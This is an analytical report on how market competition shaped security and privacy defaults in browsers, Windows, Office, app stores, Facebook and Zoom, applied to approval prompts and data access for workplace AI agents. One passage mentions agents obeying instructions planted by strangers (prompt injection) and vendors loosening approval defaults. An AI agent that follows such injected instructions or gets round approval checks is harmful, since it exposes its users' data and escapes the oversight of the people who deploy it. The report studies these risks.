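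*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that S&P and Moody's gave government debt higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. Regulatory pressure also weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

### Where competition improved care

A patch is an update that repairs a security flaw, and sometimes several vendors have to patch the same flaw in different products. In *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors and found that competition made vendors patch faster. Vendors responded both to direct rivals and to companies in other markets that shared the flaw.

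An earlier version of this research, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated that competition led vendors to release patches 52 days earlier on average, because customers compare vendors of similar products and punish the slow ones. The threat of disclosure brought patches forward by a further 24 days, because the first vendor to release a patch reveals the flaw to attackers and exposes the other affected vendors' customers.

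These are large effects, but they concern repairs to products already on sale. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the earlier decision about when to release. In the model, a monopolist releases later than would be best for society, with fewer bugs. With two competitors, the firm whose product customers value more releases earlier than the monopolist would, with more bugs, and then invests more in patching. Safety defaults are part of the launch, so patch speed is weaker evidence about them than about how quickly a vendor would block an attack that someone had already demonstrated.

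Web browsers gave a different result. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, studied 586 browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016. Patches arrived about five days sooner when there was one fewer competitor, although the benefit was smaller if the vendor dominated the market. Jo's explanation starts from the fact that browsers are free and earn money from users' traffic. In the model, vendors divide a fixed number of users according to their relative security, and each chooses this security level:

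s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

The model's inputs are the number of vendors, the share of users who will never switch, the revenue per user and the cost of security. A monopolist invests nothing in security because its users have nowhere else to go. Security is highest with two vendors and falls with each one added, because a given improvement then wins fewer users. With five vendors, each provides 20% less security than with two. Loyal users also reduce security. If half of all users will never switch, security is 29% lower than if everyone might.

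Of the 586 flaws in the browser data, 441 were in Internet Explorer, so the estimate may depend heavily on how Microsoft's patching changed over those ten years, even though Jo adjusts for a general time trend. Still, the model is a reason to doubt that going from two vendors to five has the same effect as going from one to two.

Evidence from mobile apps offers some support for the view that competition improves privacy. *Competition and Privacy in Online Markets* (Kesler, Kummer and Schulte, 2020) compared apps in Google's Play Store and found that market power was associated with more data collection. This is a correlation, and a successful app may request more data partly because it does more. Apps may also collect less data than their requested permissions allow.

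There is also some evidence from companies in general. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes research in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that engaged in misconduct later did worse in their product markets, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. This fits an argument, which Becker and Milbourn credit to Hörner (2002), that losing a good reputation may be a real threat only when customers can go elsewhere.

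### Three conditions that separate the findings

Most of the difference between these results comes from whether the paying customer wants leniency, who is harmed, and whether customers can see the harm.

| Market | Does the paying customer want leniency? | Who suffers most of the harm? | Can customers see the harm? | Result of more competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions tests | Yes | Everyone who breathes the air | Hardly | More cars pass |
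| Credit ratings, borrower pays | Yes | Investors | Only years later | Higher, less informative ratings (disputed) |
| Credit ratings, investor-paid rival enters | The rival's customers do not | Investors | Sooner, by comparing ratings | More informative S&P ratings |
| Patches, many products | No | Mostly the customer | Partly, after disclosure | Faster patches |
| Patches, browsers | No | Mostly the user | Partly, after disclosure | Slower patches |
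| Data collection by apps | No | The user | Partly, from permission requests | Less data collection |

The browser result is the exception, because more competition went with slower patching even though users do not want slow patches and suffer from them. If Jo is right, a vendor can underinvest in something its customers want because it shares the reward with too many rivals. The three conditions help predict whether competition will reward leniency, but not whether vendors will spend enough on protection.

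**What the customer wants.** Workplace agents meet this condition for some settings and not for others. An employee rushing to send a client figures before lunch doesn't want an approval prompt, just as a motorist doesn't want to fail an emissions test. She also benefits when the agent can read more of her files. But nobody wants an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions. Approval prompts and limits on data access therefore resemble emissions tests, while resistance to prompt injection resembles patching. The comparison with emissions tests is loose even for prompts, because the administrator who chooses the product may value them more than the employee who has to answer them.

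A motorist whose car passes a lax emissions test breathes very little of its exhaust, while a customer running unpatched software bears more of the harm. An employer whose agent leaks a file often loses something itself, such as a trade secret or a client's goodwill, though the client may lose more. Workplace agents therefore fall between these two cases in how much of the harm the customer bears, and they are closer to the software case when the agent handles only the employer's own information.

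**Visibility.** Of these conditions, agents do worst on whether customers can see how careful a vendor is. When a researcher discloses a software flaw, customers can compare how long each vendor takes to repair it. With a permissive default, they have no disclosure date to measure from, and they rarely learn that an agent nearly sent the wrong attachment. A public demonstration of an attack makes the risk visible for a while, since buyers can then ask every vendor whether its agent is vulnerable. If the comparison with patching holds, vendors will probably respond quickly to publicised attacks and do much less about other risks.

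Together, the studies make it plausible that competition loosens approval and data-access defaults while improving defences against known attacks, but they give no usable estimate of the size of either effect. The emissions study is the strongest evidence for loosening, and it found a small effect per competitor in a market with fixed prices and regular audits.

New garages responded most strongly to competition, and garages were no more lenient to customers who seldom switched. A similar effect among AI agents would appear as looser defaults from vendors trying to enter a workplace platform than from the platform's owner, and looser defaults for customers who could easily leave. The comparison with new garages is imperfect, because OpenAI and Anthropic are large companies with reputations to lose.

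Specialisation could weaken the pressure. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by serving niches. A vendor that sold only to hospitals or law firms might keep its prompts because those customers wanted them. But the largest workplace platforms sell to almost every kind of organisation and compete for many of the same customers.

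### How strongly defaults shape choices

Competition over defaults matters much less if customers routinely change them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019), the standard meta-analysis of the evidence on defaults, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. It found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). At that size, making an option the default would raise the share of people who end up with it from half to roughly three-quarters.

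Results varied widely around that average. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Effects were larger in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. They were also larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs, and people can easily take a vendor's setting as both.

The average is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Studies of "nudges" more broadly (changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open) suggest how large this bias may be. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 publications and estimated an average effect of 0.43. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for missing studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, the average fell to 0.04. An effect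 that small would move an option's share from 50% to about 52%.

That correction does not show that defaults have no effect, because the average combines them with reminders, labels and other techniques, many of them probably weaker. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive, and effects still varied considerably between studies. A reasonable reading is that defaults often matter, but that 0.68 is a poor estimate of any particular default's effect.

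These results are even harder to apply to workplace agents, because most of the studies observed individuals choosing for themselves. An administrator chooses for a whole organisation, so an hour spent on settings amounts to little time per employee. Large organisations also have staff whose job is to review settings, so defaults should have less effect on their choices than on those of individuals.

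The share of customers that keep a default can be a misleading measure of how many employees it covers. Suppose an agent has 100 customers, ten with 5,000 employees each and 90 with 50 each. If only the ten large customers change a default, 90% of customers keep it, but it covers only about 8% of employees. A vendor could truthfully report either figure.

Other features of an administrator's job give defaults more influence. She has many products to manage and may not know what a new agent control does. Keeping the vendor's recommended setting is easy to defend if something goes wrong, whereas a stricter one brings immediate complaints from colleagues. Any default she keeps also applies to all the employees whose settings she manages, including those who would have chosen differently but can't change it. Experiments on individuals can't show whether these effects outweigh the opposing ones.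 Answering that would take data on the settings organisations actually use, broken down by organisation size.

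## Browsers, Windows and Office: four histories of defaults under competition

Data on pass rates and patch dates show what companies did but seldom why. Microsoft's reasons are easier to trace, because the US government obtained its executives' emails for an antitrust case and its engineers later explained some of their choices on a public blog. Microsoft chose the defaults of Internet Explorer, Windows and Office, and Google chose those of Chrome, the browser that overtook Internet Explorer. The histories of these products show how vendors arrived at particular settings and how long those settings lasted. They cannot show how often competition loosens a default, because four famous products are not a representative sample.

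### Internet Explorer and ActiveX

In 1995 most people who browsed the web used Netscape's Navigator. Microsoft feared that programmers would write software for the browser instead of for Windows, which would make Windows easier to replace. According to ITPro Today's *Findings of fact in the Microsoft antitrust case*, Microsoft spent over $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer and another $30 million marketing it, and then gave it away. The court found that Microsoft's decision-makers thought they also had to restrict Netscape's access to distribution (Department of Justice, 2006). A separate Department of Justice filing quotes emails in which executives gave their goal in July 1997 as passing 50% of browser use. One of them found it "tempting" to charge for part of the browser but put market share first.

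ActiveX, which Microsoft introduced in 1996, let a web page install and run a small program, called a control, on the visitor's computer. Java, a competing technology from Sun Microsystems that Netscape supported, kept a page's programs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to the visitor's files. ActiveX had no sandbox, so an installed control could do anything the user could. Internet Explorer showed the user who had digitally signed a control and asked whether to install it, but a signature only identifies the publisher, who may be dishonest or careless. The looser design had commercial advantages for Microsoft because controls could do more than Java programs and tied web pages to Windows.

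The danger became public almost at once. In early 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, went on television to demonstrate a control that added a bank transfer to the payments waiting in the accounting program Quicken. But the worst damage of the next few years came from worms such as Code Red and Nimda, which spread in 2001 largely through flaws in Microsoft's server, browser and mail software. Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Trustworthy Computing* describes Windows systems around the world as "under siege" by the start of 2002.

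On January 15 of that year, Bill Gates sent every employee a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. When features and security conflicted, he wrote, "we need to choose security." He gave as a good example a change to the Outlook mail program that stopped email viruses. The Register, which reprinted the memo, objected that Microsoft had made that simple change only after "years of grinding public humiliation". Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, quotes an analyst who was surprised that the company was only now hearing complaints that customers had long been making loudly. As a result of the memo, 7,000 programmers were to stop development for February to take security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites a newspaper report from that week.

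The defaults changed with Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update that Microsoft released in August 2004, two and a half years after the memo and eight years after ActiveX. It turned on the Windows firewall for everyone. When a page tried to install a control, Internet Explorer now blocked it and showed a bar at the top of the window, which the user had to click before installing anything. Jon DeVaan, in *Update on UAC*, a 2009 post on Microsoft's Windows engineering blog, credits the service pack with pioneering the company's "secure by default" principle.

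Rivalry with Netscape is a good explanation for why Microsoft shipped ActiveX quickly and with so much power, though the evidence is circumstantial. The emails concern market share and pricing, and none of the quoted passages mentions security settings. Rivalry doesn't explain as well why the default lasted, because by 2002 Netscape had lost and Internet Explorer had around nine in ten users. If competition alone had kept the default loose, Microsoft could have tightened it then at little commercial risk. Instead, apart from the service pack, it released no major new version of the browser between August 2001 and October 2006. That fits Jo's model, in which a monopolist has no reason to invest in security.

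The model does not explain why the same monopolist issued the memo. Microsoft may have done so partly because it was less dominant in other markets, where companies buying servers and development tools could choose Linux or Java. Fisher (2002), in *Gates*, presented the memo as an attempt to repair the company's reputation just before it launched .Net, its new system for building business software. So weak rivalry best explains why the browser's defaults stayed loose for so long, but Microsoft may have eventually changed them because it still had to win the same customers in other markets.

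### Chrome and the risk of blocking first

Google released Chrome in September 2008, when Internet Explorer still had most of the market and Mozilla's Firefox was its main challenger. A newcomer had to give people a reason to switch, and Google offered security along with speed. Chrome ran the code that displays web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in that code still needed another way to reach the user's files. Google explained the design in a comic book published for the launch. Chrome also installed updates without needing the user's approval.

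Both features dealt with a familiar harm, malicious pages that infected computers through flaws in the browser. Neither inconvenienced users much. Silent updates made people safer by removing an interruption, because anyone who put off an update kept a flaw that attackers already knew about. Whether removing a prompt makes a default riskier therefore depends on what the software does instead.

Deciding how to handle dangerous websites was harder. If one browser refuses to open a supplier's site and another opens it, most people will conclude that the first browser is broken. A vendor that blocks dangerous sites before its rivals do may lose users, even if everyone would be safer with all browsers blocking them. Vendors mostly settled for a full-page warning that users could bypass.

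Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how often people did so, using data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it. They counted more than 25 million warnings, most of them in May and June 2013. Both browser makers were involved in the study, since Felt worked at Google and Akhawe did part of the work as an intern at Mozilla.

| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
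| --- | --- | --- |
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded malware and phishing warnings at least three-quarters of the time, which is encouraging because those warnings were almost always correct. But honest sites that are badly configured also trigger SSL warnings, so someone who continued past one may have been careless or may have correctly judged that there was no threat.

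The gap between Firefox's 33% and Chrome's 70% is partly an artefact of how each browser handled warnings. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. If a user leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times, she continues past nine of ten warnings in Chrome but one of two in Firefox, for the same behaviour. On certain important sites Chrome did not let users bypass the warning at all, which could explain up to 15 points of the difference. The Firefox figure also comes from only about 11,000 warnings, all in pre-release versions, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome.

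Earlier laboratory studies had found far more people clicking through browser warnings. In one, everyone who saw Internet Explorer 7's warning when visiting a university library's site continued to the site. But when other researchers repeated that study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, for instance because they felt safe there. Experiments on approval fatigue with AI agents may have the same bias.

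Technically skilled users seem to have been less careful. People running Chrome's nightly test version bypassed 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for people running the ordinary version. Akhawe and Felt assumed, without checking, that people who use test versions are more skilled, and the pattern did not hold for every warning. Still, a vendor that sets its defaults to suit its most enthusiastic early users may be catering to people who are unusually willing to take risks.

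The figures also give an idea of what Google would have lost by blocking pages. If Chrome had turned all its bypassable SSL warnings into blocks, it would have blocked roughly 11.7 million visits in about five weeks, counting only users who shared their data. Most of those people could still have reached the page in a rival browser.

Browser makers found several ways around this problem. Chrome shipped with a list of sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, whose SSL warnings users could not bypass. These made up 20% of all SSL warnings in Chrome and 1% in Firefox. A site that wants strict treatment is unlikely to complain about it, and its users have less reason to blame the browser. In 2014 Google also shipped a redesign of the bypassable warning, with a layout that steered people toward leaving the site, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Vendors sometimes acted together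 as well. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced on the same day that their browsers would drop two outdated versions of the web's encryption protocol in 2020, so users would gain nothing by switching from one major browser to another.

Competition is probably the best explanation for Chrome's sandbox and silent updates, because they gave a new browser something to advertise without inconveniencing users. Google may also have added them because it earns its money from people using the web, so it would benefit from a safer web even without competing browsers. Competition also gave every vendor a reason to delay blocking insecure sites, because users dislike being stopped from visiting a site.

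### Windows Vista's prompts

Windows Vista launched to consumers in January 2007 with a conservative default. Microsoft had little competition on the desktop. Gates dismissed Apple's advertisements in an interview quoted in MacRumors' *New 'Security' Get-a-Mac Ad Targets Vista* (2007), saying he didn't think the more than 90% of people who used Windows PCs saw themselves as dullards.

The default addressed an old weakness in Windows. In *User Account Control*, a blog post from October 2008, Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi reports that about 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. Any program that ran on such a machine, including malware, could change anything. Vista gave the account's owner ordinary permissions for everyday use and administrator permissions that took effect only when she approved a prompt. The prompt appeared before any system-level change,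 such as installing a program or turning off the firewall. The rest of the screen dimmed while Windows switched to a separate desktop, where malicious software could not imitate the prompt or answer it.

People hated Vista's permission prompts. In the first months, a prompt interrupted half of all sessions, and 775,312 different programs triggered one. Within a week of the launch, Apple was running a television advertisement about them. The Mac Observer's *New Apple Ad Takes a Harder Swing at Vista* describes a security agent in a black suit who stands beside the PC character and asks him to "cancel or allow" every remark. That summer, a blogger at Columbia University (2007) warned that people who got used to clicking "Yes" would lose most of the protection.

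Fathi's data partly support that warning. Consumers with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after Vista's first service pack. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most prompts followed something the user had just chosen to do, and a careful person would have approved nearly all of them. A laboratory result is stronger evidence. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, though Fathi does not give the number of participants.

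Few people turned the prompts off, however. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) used 9 million sessions from late 2007 to check a magazine editor's claim that most users did so "after mere moments". It found the prompts still on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. Fathi concedes that the off switch was hard to find, which probably explains some of this. Even so, millions of people kept a default they complained about, so a vendor cannot assume that customers will change a setting they dislike.

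Windows 7, which went on sale in October 2009, loosened the default for User Account Control. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, from January 2009, describes four levels, from a prompt for every system change to no prompts at all. At the new default, Windows prompted users when a program tried to change the system, but no longer when they changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft expected users to see prompts 29% less often, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

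Microsoft had tested the change before choosing it. DeVaan says the company gave half of a group of ordinary users the old setting and half the new one. People became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions under the old setting and 4% under the new one. The company found no meaningful difference in how often its security software removed malware from the two groups' machines. A vendor should have evidence like this before it loosens a default, but DeVaan doesn't give the groups' sizes or infection rates. If each group had 1,000 people and 1% of them normally picked up malware, a setting that raised infections by half would produce 15 cases in one group and ten in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The count would also leave out any malware that the security software missed.

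Critics found that, at the new default, a malicious program already on the machine could switch the prompts off without triggering one. DeVaan at first defended the design, arguing that malware would already have to be on the computer, and that Windows 7 and the new Internet Explorer were better at keeping it out. Dozens of readers replied that they wanted just one more prompt, for changes to the prompt setting. According to Computerworld, Microsoft agreed that same month to make the feature more secure.

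Vista's prompts had one benefit that the approval rate doesn't measure. They embarrassed software companies whose programs required administrator rights unnecessarily. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, partly because people installed less software as their machines aged. Even a prompt that users approve without thinking can push developers to write safer software, and a vendor that removes the prompt loses that pressure.

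Windows itself had produced about 40% of the prompts. The new default mainly exempted Microsoft's own components and settings, while other companies' programs still triggered prompts. Microsoft had a reasonable case for this, since it knew what its own control panels did, but it also made Microsoft's software more pleasant to use than its competitors'. Slack's rules similarly favour Slackbot.

Apple's mocking advertisement may have led Microsoft to change the prompts sooner. Fathi alludes to it, and a software reseller commented under the January post that one customer wanted to switch to Apple because of the prompts. But Microsoft had over 90% of the market, so it had more to fear from customers who kept Windows XP. The better explanation is that people found the prompts annoying and often did not understand them, a problem that a monopolist selling upgrades would also have wanted to fix.

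### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside a document, and companies use macros to automate work such as building a monthly report in Excel. Attackers email documents whose macros install malware. Office had no serious rival in large companies for most of its history, and macros made switching harder because a competitor's spreadsheet might not run them.

Office's default for macros changed more than once. O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* describes a default level, "High", that disabled every macro without a trusted signature. Office 2007 had a looser default, which Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* (2009) equates with the previous version's "Medium" level. Macros started out disabled, but a user could enable any of them, signed or not, with a click or two. Microsoft had noticed that most people dismissed warnings that kept them from opening a document,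 so that they could get on with their work. In Office 2007 the document opened with its macros off, and users could turn them on from a bar above it. This protected people who only wanted to read the document, but not those whom an attacker persuaded to turn the macros on.

Attackers became good at persuading users to enable macros. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reports that macros were used in 98% of the Office-targeted threats detected by one of the company's services, though it did not count how many succeeded. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security company Expel, which found that macro-enabled Word documents and zipped JavaScript files began 82% of the incidents it classed as "pre-ransomware" in early 2022. The 82% covers both methods, so the share due to macros alone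 was lower.

In 2016 Microsoft added a feature that let administrators block macros in files from the internet, but left it off by default. According to Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again*, small businesses and home users could not easily turn it on. Microsoft still offers such policies with the enterprise edition of its Office apps but not the business edition, so the smaller customers who most need a safe default are less able to set one.

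In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block these macros for everyone. Thurrott quotes its explanation that users were unknowingly enabling malicious macros by clicking a button. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet, and Office blocks macros in files with that label. To override this, a user has to open the file's properties and tick "Unblock", which is much harder to do by reflex than clicking a button.

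Customers using a preview version got the change from April 12, but Microsoft withdrew it in early July. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reverses Office Macro Blocking Decision* (2022) quotes the company as citing "user feedback" and promising that the withdrawal was temporary. Microsoft announced on July 20 that the block would return and began sending it to ordinary subscribers a week later. Organisations on the slowest update schedule waited until January 2023.

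Attacks changed sharply, but mostly before the block took effect. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) found that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint's count of email campaigns using the most common type of macro fell from just under 70 in October to about 21 in June. Nearly all Office users could still enable macros with a click at that point, so attackers were probably reacting to the announcement of the block. Microsoft had also announced in October that it would disable an older type of Excel macro, which accounts for part of the fall. A few large criminal groups run many of the campaigns, so a change by one group can shift the totals.

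Attackers also found substitutes for macros. Proofpoint recorded a 1,675% increase in campaigns that used Windows shortcut files and an increase of over 150% in those that used disk images. A disk image is a file that holds other files. When someone downloaded one, Windows labelled the image as coming from the internet but not the document inside it, so Office did not treat that document as a download. NCSC Ireland's *TTP Advisory* (2022) warned of the same shift in June, and Matt Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?* reported that Sophos was detecting fewer malicious Office files and more archives. These counts show that attackers changed their methods, but not whether fewer companies were infected.

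Microsoft loosened Office's macro default in 2007 and kept it for 15 years, mainly because customers had built their work around macros and complained when macros stopped running. Competition does not explain the default, since Office had no strong competitor in that time. Weak competition may have prolonged it, because a company that lost files to a malicious macro had few alternatives to Office. Microsoft relaxed Vista's prompts in less than three years. It probably acted faster there because the prompts annoyed nearly every user on the first day, while malicious macros hurt a minority of customers, who could blame the attacker or the employee who clicked.

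## App stores, social platforms and video meetings

Microsoft set most of the defaults in Windows and Office when its customers had few alternatives. Google, Facebook and Zoom each set important defaults that made access easy while they were still trying to win developers or users. Apple was usually stricter, sometimes to its own advantage.

### Phone apps and the permission screen

When Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, it reviewed every app before release. Google opened the Android Market three months later and let developers publish without review. Google was the newcomer and needed apps quickly, so competition is a likely reason for the looser rule. But Google also wanted Android to be an open system that many phone makers could adopt, and it might have skipped the review anyway.

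Google left users to judge apps for themselves. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested how well this worked. Developers had to list which of 134 permissions their app needed, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. The user saw the list on the last page before installing the app and could either accept everything or cancel. Android didn't show the list again when the app used a permission. Google had a safety reason for asking only once, since it expected people who saw too many prompts to start approving all of them.

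Felt and her colleagues surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through in-app advertisements, in September 2011. A month later they watched 25 others install apps on their own phones, without revealing that the study was about security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observed group, four of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them. Three of the people who knew about the permissions said they had stopped reading them.

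Understanding was even worse, with only eight of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answering all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. An answer counted only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, and 53% of answers contained at least one correct choice. But when Felt and colleagues asked the 25 participants a more practical question, whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, nine got it right, about as many as would by guessing. The researchers themselves discovered only after designing the survey that any app could view or edit a phone's photos without asking for permission.

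The observed group was small, so on that evidence alone the true share of people who look at permissions could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. The survey found a similar figure in a different group, which makes the result more credible. The findings also leave some room for hope, because a fifth of the observed participants knew about permissions and understood them fairly well, and a few such people can warn everyone else by writing bad reviews. Nearly a quarter of participants said they had learned about an app's permissions from reviews or news reports.

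Felt and colleagues advised against letting users grant permissions one at a time until people understood permissions better, but Google did so in October 2015 with Android 6.0. Apps had to ask for a sensitive permission when they first needed it, and users could refuse and still keep the app. iPhones already worked this way for location and contacts. As the researchers had recommended, Android also stopped showing warnings for low-risk permissions, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device. The change spread slowly because apps built for older versions of Android kept the all-or-nothing screen, and Google didn't require new apps in its store to switch until August 2018.

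Google also moved toward Apple's approach to app review, announcing automated malware scans in 2012 and human reviewers in 2015. By then most of the world's smartphones ran Android, and few developers could ignore it. This sequence fits the prediction that vendors are most permissive while they are trying to enter a market, but Google may also have been responding to growing malware or imitating Apple, whose stricter store was doing well.

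### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's best-known conservative default concerns advertising. Since 2012 iPhones have had an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Users could opt out of tracking from the start, but few did, according to *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026). In April 2021 Apple reversed the default. Before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites, an app must now show a prompt offering "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". If the user refuses, the app receives a string of zeros in place of the identifier. Apple also forbids apps from rewarding users who agree or withholding features from those who refuse.

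Rijo reports an estimate by Kraft and colleagues that the share of American users whom advertisers could track fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. That change is far larger than the average effect of a default in experiments, but it doesn't reflect the default alone, because the prompt made people choose and its design favoured refusal. Agreement to tracking has since risen, according to PPC Land (2026), from early rates of 11–15% to an industry average of 38% in the first quarter of 2026.

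Apple had commercial reasons to want the prompt. It takes a commission when people pay for apps but generally gets no share of apps' advertising revenue, so it would gain if developers started charging users. According to PPC Land, a study by the economist Reinhold Kesler found that the prompt raised the likelihood of an app charging an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points compared with apps in Google's store, or about one app in 1,400. That figure excludes subscriptions and in-app purchases. Apple may have gained more from advertising. A legal note on LexBlog (2025) cites an October 2021 *Financial Times* report about a "windfall" for Apple's own advertising business.

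Apple exempts its own advertising business from the tracking prompt because that business uses only data from Apple's own services. Apple did not ask users' permission for its personalised advertisements until September 2021, when it added a separate prompt. Regulators and critics compared this with the tracking prompt it requires other companies to show. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noticed that the button to refuse was at the top of the tracking prompt but at the bottom of Apple's own. The tracking prompt also had a warning hand symbol.

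France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its App Tracking Transparency prompt. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, the authority objected that app publishers also had to show a second prompt to comply with French privacy law, so users had to agree twice but only had to refuse once. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy. If 60% of people agreed to each prompt independently, only 36% would agree to both. The French data protection authority had advised that small changes could remove the duplication without weakening users' protection. *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* lists the fine as under appeal, with the merits undecided as of April 2026. Italy fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025.

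Germany's competition authority closed its own case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple agreed to remove the hand symbol and the word "tracking" from its consent prompt, and to let publishers write up to 4,000 characters about why they want the data. Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* quotes Apple as saying that the existing prompt was "clear, easy-to-understand and effective", and that Germany's data protection authorities agreed. *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt* (Mendes, 2026) reports that developers can choose the new version throughout the EU and must use it in some countries. *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of those countries at five and adds that apps may ask again a year after a refusal.

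Whether this makes users better off is disputed. The president of the German authority said that maximising consent to personalised advertising was "expressly not our aim". The journalist Markus Reuter (2026) argues in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* that the decision weakens a good warning and that German newspaper publishers had pushed for the case. Both have a point, because Apple's prompt protected people from a harm they could hardly see, but Apple also made it harder for other companies to get consent than for itself. A workplace platform that required approval prompts for outside agents but not for its own could face the same objection, and regulators might respond by loosening the rule for outsiders instead of tightening it for the owner.

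### Facebook and friends' data

Facebook opened its site to outside developers in 2007, when MySpace was still the larger social network. With a user's permission, an app could collect her profile, her list of friends and some information about those friends. Boing Boing's *Facebook only pretended to shut down access to friends' data in 2015* (2018) states that Facebook offered friends' data to attract developers. This is plausible, since apps with this data could do more and spread faster, but a blog's summary is weak evidence of a company's motives. Facebook executive Ime Archibong, in *API and Other Platform Product Changes* (2018), explained the sharing as an attempt to build a more personalised and connected experience.

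By default, Facebook shared users' friends-only posts with the apps their friends used, even if the users had never used those apps themselves. To prevent this, they had to find a separate opt-out setting. Facebook warned users about this sharing on its main privacy page, but removed the warning four months after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, finalized a 2012 privacy order against the company. These details come from the US government's 2019 complaint against Facebook, which the privacy group EPIC (2019) obtained and published.

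In April 2014 Facebook announced that new apps could no longer collect friends' data and gave existing apps a year to stop. It also began reviewing apps that wanted more than basic access. *What to Expect on April 30* (Cross, 2015) told developers that Facebook would remove any permission its reviewers had not approved by that date. But the Justice Department alleged that Facebook privately exempted dozens of favoured developers from the stricter default, letting them keep access to friends' data, in some cases until June 2018.

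By 2014 Facebook had overtaken MySpace and no longer needed to offer developers so much. This seems to fit Anderson's account of software markets, in which a company is generous to developers while it is growing and stricter once it has beaten its rivals. The timing also counts against the idea that scandal was the main cause of the stricter rules, because the biggest scandal came later.

In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz called "This Is Your Digital Life". Facebook (2018) estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. About 270,000 had installed the app, each exposing roughly 320 others on average. More than 99% of the people affected were therefore exposed by someone else's decision, which is an externality. The quiz had collected the data before Facebook closed access, and the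 new default could not retrieve it.

More restrictions followed the scandal. In *API Updates and Important Changes*, O'Neil (2019) announced a policy against apps of little use, such as personality quizzes. In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion. That month, five years after announcing the stricter default, Facebook was still looking for exceptions to it. Its *Cleaning Up Data Access for Partners* (2019) warned that the company would "inevitably find more examples" of products where it could restrict access.

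### The click that Zoom removed

Zoom is the closest parallel to workplace agents, because it competed with Microsoft, Cisco and several others for business customers and removed a security prompt to make its software easier to use. In 2018 Apple changed its Safari browser to ask for confirmation before a web page opened another program, as a defence against malicious sites. Anyone who clicked a link to a Zoom meeting would then also have to click "Allow".

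Zoom avoided Safari's prompt by hiding a small web server on its users' computers. The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) describes how it worked. A July 2018 update, which Zoom presented as minor bug fixes, put the server on 3.8 million Macs. When someone clicked a meeting link, the server opened Zoom without the prompt. The server stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom and could reinstall it if they later clicked a meeting link.

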